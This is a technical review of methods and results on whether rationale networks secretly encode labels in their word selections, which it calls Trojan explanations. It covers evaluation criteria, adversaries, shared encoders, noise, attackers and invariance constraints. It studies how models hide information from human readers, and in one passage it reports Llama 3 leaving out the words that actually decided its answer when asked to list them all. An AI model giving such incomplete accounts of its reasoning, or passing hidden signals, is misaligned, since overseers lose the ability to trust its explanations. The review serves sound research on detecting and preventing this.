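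An example from the paper shows why the second term is needed. An input has three random bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. If *c* is 1, the label matches *a* 90% of the time, and if *c* is 0, it matches *b* 90% of the time. The table gives the scores in bits, with α set to 20, the value Puli and colleagues use.

| Selection rule | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *c* | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
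| Always *a* | −0.88 | 0 | −0.88 |
| *a* or *b*, as *c* decides | −0.64 | 0.15 | −3.57 |
| *c*, with *a* or *b* as it decides | −0.47 | 0 | −0.47 |

The last rule is the best on both scores, and Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, a selection with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But that rule needs to select two bits. If the limit is one, EVAL-X scores the third rule, which hides *c*, above any rule that does not encode. Since rationale networks always have a length limit, the proof does little to rule out encoding in them. The proof is also about probabilities, whereas Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy, which ignores the evaluator's confidence.

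Testing the leftover text does not catch the third rule either. When *c* is 1 and the rule selects *a*, the remaining bits, *b* and *c*, carry no information about the label. The selection therefore appears to contain everything relevant, even though *c* determined what the rule selected.

REAL-X itself encoded when Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature. Its selections matched the third rule for at least 80% of inputs on artificial data with the same structure. They also matched it for every image in a test on four-patch images, where the colour of one half decided which of two animal pictures gave the label. No single patch contained both the colour and the animal, so REAL-X could not have been both accurate and complete. Its predictor did not learn a private code, but its selector still left out the feature that guided its choices. A tight length limit can therefore cause encoding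 even when the training method prevents collusion.

Puli and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model Llama 3, using short reviews that described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model to predict the sentiment about the film and list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the ending that determined which one applied. This shows that a model can omit relevant words even when asked for all of them. The figure may not hold for current models, since Llama 3 dates from 2024 and the reviews were artificial.

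STRIPE-X depends on estimates of several probabilities, and a large α magnifies errors in them. When α is 20, an error of 0.05 bits in ENCODE-METER changes the score by 1 bit, which is the entropy of an evenly split binary label. The test worked well on examples with a few features or patches, but Puli and colleagues did not apply it to rationale networks on full-length reviews.

### Do trained rationale networks leak the label?

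Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for signs of codes in models trained on ordinary text. They trained a separate network to predict each model's decision from its mask alone, without the words. The table gives this network's accuracy in per cent. "Bastings" is the model with partial weights by Bastings and colleagues, and a dash means that training did not converge.

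| Dataset | Guessing | RNP | Bastings | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Medical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| Newsgroup posts | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Product reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

If RNP's decisions on IMDB were evenly split, an accuracy of 69.1% means that the mask carried at least 0.11 bits about them. This is a leak, but a much smaller one than the full bit carried by the first-word, last-word code. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the result does not prove the predictor used this signal. A mask can also be informative without acting as a code, for example if unhappy reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end. And if a model favours one answer, always predicting that answer would beat the guessing rate in the table.

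They also predicted the decisions from the length of the selected text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. For RNP on IMDB, this gave an accuracy of 57.8%, compared with 51.2% for the same features of the full review. Across models and datasets, accuracy was about 1 to 7 points higher with features of the selections than with those of the full text. The selections evidently carry a little information in a form that no reader would notice.

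Jacovi and Goldberg call such selections Trojan explanations, because the information reaches the predictor in a way the reader does not expect. They also describe a second failure, the dominant selector, in which the selected words look sensible. In a fictional review, the writer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it was so short. Suppose that "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed", and that the selector has learned to imitate human rationales, which would avoid "Iran". The selector can then decide on "negative" because of "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor. The reader sees a forgivable mistake about one word and misses the prejudice about a country. High agreement with human annotations would make this failure harder to spot.

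### Should the prediction come first?

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that no rationale network can guarantee either of the things its users are likely to assume, that the selected words are a neutral summary on which the predictor based its decision or that they are evidence for a decision already made. A generator trained on the label may choose a label before it selects the words, in which case the summary is not neutral. But the design presents the selection as coming before the decision, so it does not openly offer the words as evidence for a decision already made.

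Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, in a scheme called predict-select-verify. The predictor first classifies the full text. A selector then looks for words from which the same predictor reaches the same answer, and a check confirms that it does. Since the decision comes first, the selection cannot influence it. Accuracy does not suffer either, whereas in the results they collected, RNP made between 7% and 160% more errors than a comparable model that read the full text. *This Reads Like That* (2023) repeats Jacovi and Goldberg's objections to rationale networks and describes their proposal as extending the selection until it yields the original prediction. MaRC, the mask-optimising method of Brinner and Zarrieß, also predicts before it selects.

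This approach loses the exclusion guarantee because the predictor has read the whole text. "Iran" could still be the real reason for its answer, and the check confirms only that "disappointed" would have been enough. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and claim only that the selection supports the decision.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, agree about the problem but reject this solution because it runs the predictor on texts with missing words, for which its answers may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg try to prevent this by also training the predictor on randomly masked texts. Zheng and colleagues want the rationale to come before the prediction, and argue that people must then be able to understand how the generator chooses the rationale.

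Zheng and colleagues support the argument with a deliberately misleading model. A black-box classifier reads the full text and decides whether it is positive or negative. A selector then passes on the first word if the answer is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and a second classifier learns to recover the answer from the number of words. This model is clearly not interpretable. In a less obvious version, the selector passes on the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the answer. A single network could learn to imitate the black box and the selector together, and the result would look like a normal rationale network with sensible rationales. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting a rationale without understanding how it was selected is no different from accepting a black-box prediction.

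To find out how predictable real generators are, they trained RNP and the Bastings model on sentences from film reviews and replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". They kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selection changed in 22.6% of these cases for RNP and 33.5% for the Bastings model. More than 70% of the changes in the Bastings model affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

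These results show that the selections are hard to predict, but not that they encode the label. A sentence may have several equally good phrases, and a tiny change can affect which one the model selects. The figures for the Bastings model may also overstate its instability, because Zheng and colleagues counted any word with a weight above zero as selected.

People need to understand the generator if the rationale is meant to explain a decision, but less so if it is meant to explain the data. If a predictor that never trained with the generator can recover the label from the selected words, those words are informative, however the generator found them. But a researcher could still miss a word like "Iran" that predicts the label but is never selected.

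## What stops the two networks from agreeing on a code?

REAL-X prevents a private code by training its predictor only on random selections. Most other remedies keep RNP's joint training and add something that makes a code harder to use.

### An adversary that reads the complement

A generator that sends a code does not need to select the real evidence, so the evidence usually stays in the complement, the words left unselected. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore proposes a three-player model with a complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from only the unselected words. Training penalizes the generator if the complement predictor does too well.

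The paper requires the complement to leave more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, by some margin *h*:

*H*(*Y* | *X*₋*Z*) ≥ *H*(*Y* | *Z*) + *h*

In training, this condition becomes the penalty

max(*L*ₚ − *L*c + *h*, 0)

where *L*ₚ is the predictor's loss and *L*c is the complement predictor's. The generator minimises *L*ₚ plus a weighted version of this penalty, along with one-sided limits on length and transitions.

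Suppose *h* is 0.5 bits and the penalty has a weight of 1. If the generator selects the real reason, the predictor's loss might be 0.2 and the complement predictor's 0.9. The penalty is then zero and the total is 0.2. With a code, the predictor's loss might be 0, but the real reason is still in the complement, so the complement predictor's loss is only 0.1. The penalty and the total are then both 0.4, which is worse than selecting the real reason. Under RNP, which lacks this penalty, the code would have had the lower loss. Codes based on position are especially easy for the complement predictor to decode, because the complement has gaps exactly where the rationale has words. With the first-word, last-word code, the complement predictor can tell which of the two words is missing.

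The paper proves that a selection rule is a global optimum of the generator's objective if it is sufficient, comprehensive by the margin *h* and within the size limits. The proof assumes that both predictors are powerful enough to reach the true conditional entropies. Each term of the objective is then lowest when its matching condition holds, so a rule that meets every condition minimizes the total. The printed proof reverses some signs, but the argument works with the usual ones.

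The theorem doesn't help if no rule meets all the conditions. In the swamp-water review, for example, any short rationale leaves plenty of evidence in the unselected text. The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach the optimum, and the model trains on the two predictors' accuracies instead of their losses.

### Telling the generator the label

The same paper introduces a second change, the introspective generator. An ordinary classifier first reads the full text and predicts a label, and the generator receives this prediction along with the text. Knowing the predicted label should make it easier to find the words that support it, but it also gives the generator exactly the information that a code would carry.

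The researchers tested both changes on beer appearance, with the ratings reduced to good or bad. A classifier that read the full text was 87.59% accurate. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, 10% selected | Precision, 10% selected | Accuracy, 20% selected | Recall, 20% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 65.70 | 17.75 | 72.31 | 19.84 |
| RNP | 82.05 | 86.14 | 83.88 | 79.98 |
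| RNP with complement predictor | 83.45 | 86.54 | 84.25 | 85.16 |
| Introspective | 87.10 | 68.37 | 87.50 | 59.63 |
| Introspective with complement predictor | 86.16 | 85.67 | 86.86 | 79.40 |

Without the complement predictor as an adversary, introspection brought accuracy almost up to the full-text level, but precision fell by about 18 points because the predictor was getting the label from something other than the relevant words. Adding the complement predictor restored the precision and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

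At 10%, the two models with a complement predictor had nearly the same precision, but the introspective one was 2.7 points more accurate. Its selections may have included better words from the right sentences, or they may still have encoded a little of the classifier's prediction. Adding the adversary to plain RNP barely changed precision and mainly improved recall, as a penalty on leftover evidence should.

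For a harder test, the researchers used only the part of each review that discusses appearance, extracting the text between a marker such as "appearance:" and the next marker. They also tested the models on classifying the relation between two marked terms in a sentence into one of 19 classes. For models trained without an adversary, they trained a separate complement predictor afterwards. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

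| Model | Beer, rationale | Beer, complement | Relations, rationale | Relations, complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| RNP | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| RNP with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Introspective | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| Introspective with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

On the beer texts, when the introspective generator had no adversary, the complement (the text outside its rationale) predicted the label with 85.8% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the whole text. The rationale also predicted the label very well, but removing it took away almost no useful information. With the adversary, the complement's accuracy fell to 73.6%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing. Rationales in this test averaged eight words, so much of the evidence had to remain outside them.

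The researchers also asked two people outside the team to read these beer texts with the rationale replaced by asterisks. Each evaluator first guessed the sentiment and then said whether the remaining words gave enough evidence. The guess came first because evaluators who could answer "unknown" might have done so to save time.

| Rationale removed | "Unknown" answers | Correct guesses | Correct guesses without the "unknown" answers |
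|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 43.5% | 63.5% | 69.0% |
| Introspective with complement predictor | 54.0% | 58.0% | 66.3% |

The new model left less evidence behind, and the difference in "unknown" answers is statistically significant. But the two models differ in both introspection and the adversary, so the study can't separate their effects. The evaluators agreed on 76% of the "unknown" judgements in a sample of 50.

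In another experiment, RNP tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". The researchers suspect that the generator had divided colour words into a positive and a negative half. RNP's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 80.4% for their model, which chose phrases like "huge tan" and "thick lacing". The two networks may have been using a private code, but colour is also a real part of a beer's appearance, so these selections may just be weak evidence.

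The results on AskUbuntu were poor. With 20% of each question selected, the adversary raised RNP's mean average precision from 43.6 to 48.6, but the complement still scored 46.1. The researchers point out that these questions contain more informative words than a short rationale can include.

### What the complement cannot reveal

Comprehensiveness pushes the generator to select every word that helps predict the label, whether or not people would consider it a reason. One sentence in the relation task describes working for a software company to pay off college loans. The two marked terms, "software" and "company", are enough to identify the relation, and RNP selected them with little else. The three-player model added "working for" and "loans", probably because such words often occur with the label in the training data.

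Even when the complement reveals nothing about the class, the selection can still be a code, as the three-bit example from Puli and colleagues showed. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) gives another example, in which the features "fish" and "fruit" carry no information about the class. The generator selects different features for each class, so the cooperating classifier is always right. The paper concludes that an adversary reading the complement might fail to force informative selections.

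### One encoder for both networks

*FR* uses one encoder for both the generator and the predictor instead of adding a third player. The encoder first processes the full review, and a small linear layer turns each word's vector into a probability of selection. The masked review then goes through the same encoder, and a second linear layer predicts the label. The loss is the same as RNP's, with a target length and a penalty for broken phrases.

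In theory, a predictor with its own encoder can specialise in whatever the generator selects. In one negative aroma review, RNP selected only a hyphen and correctly predicted "negative". A shared encoder must also represent complete reviews well enough for the generator to find the relevant words, which should make it harder for the predictor to rely on hyphens. For the same review, FR selected "stale cereal grains dominate" and a few words after it.

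The paper supports this with a theorem. A word counts as uninformative here if adding it to any subset of the review leaves the label's probabilities unchanged. According to the theorem, if FR reaches the best possible loss, its predictor gives the same output for any two rationales made up entirely of uninformative words, so it could not use such rationales to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

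The proof has gaps. Its first step is that an uninformative word should not change the prediction, so the generator must select the same original words as before. But two different selections can lead to the same prediction. The next step is that the encoder's vectors must be unchanged because the linear layer's output is unchanged. But a linear layer reduces 200 numbers to one score, so many different vectors produce the same output. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis applies mainly to idealised models that fit the data perfectly. In practice, an encoder powerful enough to tell a full review from a masked one could treat the two differently and still read a code.

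The experiments are more convincing. When the models selected about as many words as people had marked, FR raised F1 from 58.1% to 73.4% on beer aroma and by 7 to 11 points on the three hotel aspects, but it gained only 1.5 points over RNP on palate.

In the most direct test, the researchers first trained the generator to use a code, selecting a review's first word for one class and leaving it out for the other. They stopped when this signal reached a chosen accuracy, then trained both networks normally on beer palate.

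| Accuracy of the initial signal | RNP, F1 | FR, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 43.9 | 59.6 |
| Above 65% | 42.7 | 63.4 |
| Above 70% | 10.8 | 58.1 |
| Above 75% | 8.8 | 51.0 |

In the last row, RNP still predicted 87.6% of the labels correctly. FR mostly moved away from the code, although its F1 was 16 points below its normal 67.0%. This shows that a shared encoder helps training move away from a code, but it doesn't show that a shared encoder makes codes impossible.

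Part of the benefit may come from slowing the predictor down. The researchers had found that RNP worked best when its predictor learned at about a fifth of the generator's speed, and they designed FR partly to balance the two speeds without tuning. Later experiments with DR showed that sharing an encoder was not enough with BERT.

### Noise between the generator and the predictor

The two networks can use a code only if the generator's signals reliably reach the predictor. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, interfere with this by replacing some of the selected words with random ones before the predictor reads them. They do this only during training and mostly replace unimportant words, so if the generator uses full stops as signals, they should often be replaced.

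They measure importance by TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare across the collection. If *w*ᵢ is a word's TF-IDF and *w*max is the highest in the text, the probability of replacing the word is

(*w*max − *w*ᵢ) / Σ(*w*max − *w*ⱼ) × *p* × (number of words in the text)

where the sum covers every word and *p* sets the overall amount of noise. Take the text "the film is superb", with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9 and *p* at 0.2. The program replaces "the" and "is" with a probability of 29% each and "film" with 22%, and never replaces "superb". It also avoids inserting words that strongly suggest a label.

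Storek and colleagues tested this on a version of A2R with BERT as the generator. BeerAdvocate had asked for its reviews to be withdrawn, so the researchers instead used 40,000 film reviews from IMDb for training and 2,000 annotated reviews from ERASER for testing. The table gives averages over five runs, in per cent. "Fixed" means that the generator's BERT parameters did not change during training.

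| Task | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | F1 without noise | F1 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New film benchmark, fixed generator | 85.0 | 85.8 | 30.0 | 30.5 |
| New film benchmark, trained generator | 82.4 | 87.9 | 27.6 | 33.3 |
| ERASER film reviews | 84.0 | 85.7 | 36.4 | 38.6 |
| MultiRC | 66.1 | 66.4 | 19.3 | 23.8 |
| FEVER | 82.1 | 78.2 | 36.7 | 39.5 |

Without noise, the trained generator chose worse rationales than the fixed one on the new benchmark, but with noise it chose better ones. This fits the theory that a powerful generator is more likely to invent a code. But the trained generator's accuracy without noise had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so some runs went badly wrong, and noise may have helped mainly by preventing such runs.

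The best amount of noise varied from 0.05 on FEVER to 0.3 on MultiRC, and accuracy on FEVER was almost 4 points lower with even the smallest amount. The model sometimes learned to avoid common words that belonged in the rationale, such as "film".

The method rarely replaces unusual words, so the two networks could still use a private code made of rare words. It also replaces words without changing their positions, so they could still use the first-word, last-word code.

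In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues later tested RNP with added noise on beer reviews. At all three rationale lengths, F1 rose on appearance but fell by 9 to 13 points on palate. They were testing a rival method and ran each setting once, so these results are only suggestive.

### Can selection create a correlation in clean data?

That rival method starts from the claim that codes can come from the generator's selection of patterns. Liu and colleagues call a pattern *T* trivial if it is independent of the label in the dataset, so that *P*(*Y* | *T*) = *P*(*Y*). A full stop is an example, since almost every review contains one. However, the predictor only receives the patterns that a particular generator *g* selects, so it learns *P*(*Y* | *T*, *g*). This can differ from *P*(*Y*) even if the dataset has no misleading cues of its own.

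Suppose an untrained generator selects a full stop in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones. Among rationales with a full stop, 55% are then positive, so the predictor learns to treat the full stop as slightly positive. Selecting a full stop now lowers the loss on positive reviews and raises it on negative ones, so the generator's next updates strengthen the pattern. The paper shows a positive appearance review for which RNP selected only a full stop, though it describes the example as picked for effect.

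The reasoning is sound, and the inequality is nearly the one Puli and colleagues use to define encoding. The paper's first experiment, the beer-aroma test, is weaker support for it. One predictor reached about 95% training accuracy on near-random fragments, while a full-text predictor scored only about 58% on them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first predictor had learned correlations created by the selection.

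Overfitting explains the result better. The training set had 30,338 reviews, and a selection of about 14 words is nearly always unique, so a network can memorise the label for each selection. The generator was not rewarded for helping the predictor, so it had no incentive to select differently for positive and negative reviews. Most importantly, the high accuracy did not carry over to the validation reviews. The same generator selects words from those reviews, so a real correlation between its choices and the label should have held there too. The first-word, last-word code, for example, would work just as well on new reviews.

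The experiment shows how a code could begin, but not that one had formed. A predictor that can fit almost any fragments puts little pressure on the generator to select better ones, and may reward it for accidental patterns.

### An attacker that looks for the code

Liu and colleagues' remedy, A2I (attack to inspection and instruction), adds a second generator called the attacker. The attacker reads the same review and selects words that make the predictor give the wrong label. For two classes coded as 0 and 1, its loss is

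*H*c(1 − *Y*, *p*(*a*(*X*)))

where *a*(*X*) is the attacker's selection, *p* is the predictor and *H*c is the cross-entropy. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and get the answer "positive". If the predictor relies on real praise of the colour, a negative review often has none to select.

The predictor then receives an instruction to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative. Its loss gets an extra term,

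*H*c([0.5, 0.5], *p*(*a*(*X*)))

which is lowest when the predictor gives both labels a probability of one half. Training alternates between updating the attacker and updating the other two networks. The attacker has a length penalty but no contiguity penalty, since trivial patterns are often scattered.

Real reviews often mix praise and criticism, so the attacker may select real evidence and teach the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues calculate what happens in that case. Suppose a positive phrase occurs in a share *P*₁ of positive reviews and *P*₂ of negative ones, and that the generator always selects it from the positive reviews and the attacker from the negative ones. The predictor's loss is lowest when it gives the phrase a probability of being positive of

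1 − *P*₂ / (2(*P*₁ + *P*₂))

If the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, this never falls below 0.75, so the predictor still treats it as positive.

The same formula reveals a limit of the method, because it also applies to a full stop that appears in every review:

| Selected text | Share of positive reviews | Share of negative reviews | Predictor's probability of "positive" | Loss on a positive review (bits) |
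|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise found only in positive reviews | 80% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Praise found in some negative reviews | 80% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| A full stop | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The instruction does not remove the code, because the predictor would still classify the full stop as positive. But it penalizes the code more than a real reason, so training pushes the generator towards giving real reasons.

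### How much the attacker helps

Liu and colleagues added A2I to both RNP and FR. The table gives F1 in per cent. They took the hotel scores for RNP and FR without A2I from the original FR paper.

| Aspect | Share selected | RNP | RNP with A2I | FR | FR with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 10% | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer appearance | 20% | 72.1 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Beer appearance | 30% | 65.7 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
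| Beer aroma | 10% | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer aroma | 20% | 49.8 | 54.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Beer aroma | 30% | 52.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Beer palate | 10% | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Beer palate | 20% | 58.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 53.7 |
| Beer palate | 30% | 41.5 | 43.7 | 40.1 | 44.2 |
| Hotel location | 10% | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service | 10% | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
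| Hotel cleanliness | 10% | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

F1 rose in all 24 comparisons. On the beer reviews, the average gain was 4.4 points over RNP and 3.0 over FR.

All the text experiments used a single random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Liu and colleagues argue that improvements in so many settings cannot be luck. The consistency is good evidence that the method helps, but it is little help in estimating the size of any one gain. In other work by Liu's group, RNP's F1 on aroma varied widely from run to run. Using the same seed for both models does not remove this variation, because adding a third network changes how training proceeds.

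The researchers did use five seeds for two datasets of graphs, where the model selects nodes instead of words. A2I raised RNP's F1 from 36.4% to 40.0% on one and from 43.2% to 44.6% on the other. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation of RNP's F1 across runs.

With BERT, A2I raised FR's F1 on beer appearance from 26.4% to 33.6%, on aroma from 34.8% to 40.5% and on palate from 30.9% to 33.3%. These scores are still far below those of the small recurrent networks, so a code that the attacker can find is probably not the main reason rationale networks struggle with BERT.

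Liu and colleagues also measured how often the attacker changed the predictor's answer. It succeeded very often against ordinary RNP and about half the time against a predictor trained with the instruction, which is roughly the rate expected if the predictor were guessing. They take the high success rate against RNP as proof that RNP had learned trivial patterns.

Some of the gain in F1 may come from better separation of the aspects rather than from preventing a code. A review that praises a beer's look may criticise its taste, and an attacker can fool a predictor that confuses the two by selecting the criticism, without using any code. The paper says that the instruction would then teach the predictor to treat comments about taste as neutral, which would still be a real improvement. Counting how often the attacker selected punctuation rather than opinions would help to distinguish the two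 explanations.

A code can also leave an attacker with little to exploit. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. Each positive review contains a different rare word, and a single negative review contains all 100 of these words. Each word is uninformative because it appears once in each class. If the generator selects the rare word from every positive review, the predictor can learn to read all 100 words as positive, and the attacker can exploit this in only one negative review.

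Merlin-Arthur classifiers have the same weakness. In them, a generator called Merlin cooperates with a classifier called Arthur, and a similar attacker, Morgana, tries to make Arthur misclassify. Arthur can abstain when the evidence is unconvincing, whereas A2I's predictor has to learn to output "half and half". *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) restates the guarantee for two classes. If Merlin's features almost always lead Arthur to the right label, and Morgana's almost never lead Arthur to a wrong one, then Merlin's features must be informative. But the guarantee weakens when features are distributed as unevenly as the rare words are, because Merlin can then use uninformative features and still meet both conditions.

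### Alternating updates and learning from a teacher

*Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats codes, interlocking and misleading cues in the data as one problem, which it calls mode collapse. It argues that errors in the predictor's feedback leave the generator with no incentive to try other selections. Its method, PORAT, interrupts normal training at intervals to update the predictor with the generator fixed, then the generator with the predictor fixed, and finally both together.

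They report F1 gains of up to 8.1% over the best earlier methods on nine beer and hotel datasets. But their main theorem seems too strong. It implies that any error in the predictor's estimate stops the generator from exploring, yet every predictor makes errors early in training, and RNP often learns good selections anyway. All three kinds of update also minimise RNP's original loss. The updates may help the networks leave a poor selection, but a code with the lowest possible loss remains the best solution.

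In 2026, Dai and Goebel wrote that rationale networks remain vulnerable to covert communication between the generator and the predictor. They suggest limiting it with a teacher network. Their method, REKD, first trains a large rationale network as the teacher, then trains a smaller student network to imitate the teacher's selections and predictions as well as to learn from the labels. Having to match the teacher's selections leaves the student less freedom to develop its own code.

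This only helps if the teacher has no code, because the student would learn any code the teacher used. Dai and Goebel say that researchers should validate the teacher first, but their experiments measure only how accurately each model predicts from a short selection. They reject agreement with human annotations as an objective measure. They argue that if a biased dataset leads a model to diagnose cancer from a hospital's name, the name is an honest rationale and a useful warning.

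Accuracy alone cannot detect a code, since a perfect code would get the highest score. On IMDB film reviews, Dai and Goebel's method raised the accuracy of the student, a small BERT model, from 88.1% to 90.6% with about 10% of the words selected. The same model scored 88.9% when it read every word. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's rationales contain strong patterns that the student had missed. Imitating the teacher's predictions could explain part of the gain, and so could a code learned from the teacher. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give the student's selections to a predictor that had trained with neither network.

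## What does the criterion select when the data contain misleading cues?

A misleading cue, also called a spurious cue, is text that correlates with the label without being the reason for it. An outside predictor can be used to detect a private code, because it never learned the code, but not a spurious cue, because the cue does predict the label in the dataset.

*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu et al., 2023) gives an example from criminal law. A defendant punches a man in a quarrel, and the man falls and hits his head. The defendant tries to revive him, but he later dies in hospital. The charge is manslaughter, but words about violence and death usually accompany intentional homicide, which is a more common charge. A model can therefore learn to select those words and predict intentional homicide, overlooking the text that shows the death was unintended.

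Cues like this one are already in the data, whereas Liu and colleagues (2025) studied cues that a generator can create through its own selections.

### Three sentences that predict equally well

In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang and colleagues use a small example to show why MMI cannot separate reasons from cues. It concerns a beer review with a good rating for smell. One sentence describes the smell, one gives an overall verdict and one describes the palate. Each sentence is either positive or negative, and the three relate to the smell rating in different ways:

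- The smell sentence is the cause of the rating. It is positive half the time. The rating is good in 90% of cases when the sentence is positive, and bad in 90% of cases when it is negative.
- The overall verdict is an effect of the rating, since a reviewer who likes the smell tends to like the beer. It matches the rating 90% of the time.
- The palate sentence is a bystander with no direct link to the rating. It is positive if the other two sentences are both positive, negative if both are negative, and random if they disagree.

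The bystander predicts the rating as well as the other two do. When the rating is good, the smell sentence and the verdict are both positive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they disagree with probability 0.18. The palate sentence is therefore positive with probability 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90. By the same calculation, it is negative with probability 0.90 when the rating is bad.

Good and bad ratings are equally common, so each sentence on its own predicts the rating correctly 90% of the time and carries 0.531 bits of information about it. MMI therefore does not favor the smell sentence when a model may select one sentence.

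A longer rationale does not solve the problem. The smell sentence and the verdict together carry 0.742 bits, more than any other pair, so a model allowed to select two sentences should select the verdict along with the real reason.

Trained models do select misleading cues. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) includes a review with a positive label for aroma, written by someone who could detect only "a malty cherry whiff" in a smoky bar. RNP predicted the right label but selected only text about the palate.

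### A second environment

Chang and colleagues' solution also requires the environment that each review comes from. An environment is a part of the data in which some kinds of text are more or less common than elsewhere. They suggest the brand of beer as an example, since some brands look better and others taste better. Their central assumption is that the real cause predicts the label in the same way in every environment.

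Suppose that in a second environment the smell sentence is positive 60% of the time instead of 50%, and nothing else changes. Good ratings then make up 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the total. The verdict still matches the rating 90% of the time, but a positive verdict is now more trustworthy because good ratings are more common:

*P*(good | positive verdict) = (0.58 × 0.9) / (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1) = 0.522/0.564 = 0.926

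The table gives the full set of probabilities. In the first environment, all of them are 0.900.

| Sentence | Good rating if the sentence is positive, second environment | Bad rating if the sentence is negative, second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Overall verdict | 0.926 | 0.867 |
| Palate | 0.912 | 0.883 |

Only the smell sentence keeps its original probabilities. Chang and colleagues turn this into a constraint on the MMI problem:

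maximise *I*(*Y*; *Z*) over masks *M* in *S*, subject to *Y* ⊥ *E* | *Z*

Here *E* is the environment, and ⊥ means that *Y* and *E* are independent once the rationale is known. A reader who has the rationale should learn nothing more about the label from knowing which environment the review came from.

The constraint is needed even more when a model trains on both environments together. With equal numbers of reviews from each, the verdict carries 0.5280 bits about the rating, the palate sentence 0.5268 and the smell sentence 0.5264. MMI would therefore pick the verdict, by only 0.0012 bits.

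However, the constraint excludes the verdict only as a replacement for the smell sentence, not as an addition to it. In this example, the probability of a good rating given both sentences is the same in the two environments, so the pair satisfies the constraint. The pair also carries more information than the smell sentence alone. To exclude the verdict completely, a model needs either a limit of one sentence or environments that also differ in how closely the verdict follows the rating. Chang and colleagues expect real environments to differ in more ways than the two in their example.

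### A game between three networks

Independence is hard to impose directly on a neural network, so Chang and colleagues rewrite the constraint in terms of entropy. Extra information never increases the average uncertainty about a label, so *H*(*Y* | *Z*, *E*) is at most *H*(*Y* | *Z*). The two are equal exactly when the environment provides no information about the label beyond what the rationale provides.

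Their model, INVRAT, estimates both quantities with separate predictors. The first receives only the rationale, and its lowest possible loss, *L*ᵢ, is *H*(*Y* | *Z*). The second also receives the environment, and its lowest possible loss, *L*ₑ, is *H*(*Y* | *Z*, *E*). The generator then minimises

*L*ᵢ + λ · *h*(*L*ᵢ − *L*ₑ)

where *h* is an increasing function, such as *h*(*t*) = *t* or *h*(*t*) = max(*t*, 0), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The generator cooperates with the first predictor and competes with the second. Whenever the second predictor gains an advantage from the environment, the penalty rises and the generator has to look for other text.

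In the three-sentence example, knowing the environment lowers the uncertainty by 0.0017 bits if the rationale is the verdict, by 0.0004 bits if it is the palate sentence and not at all if it is the smell sentence. With *h*(*t*) = *t*, a weight slightly above 1 makes the smell sentence the best choice. But detecting differences this small would require very precise estimates of the two trained networks' losses, so in practice INVRAT needs environments that differ much more than these.

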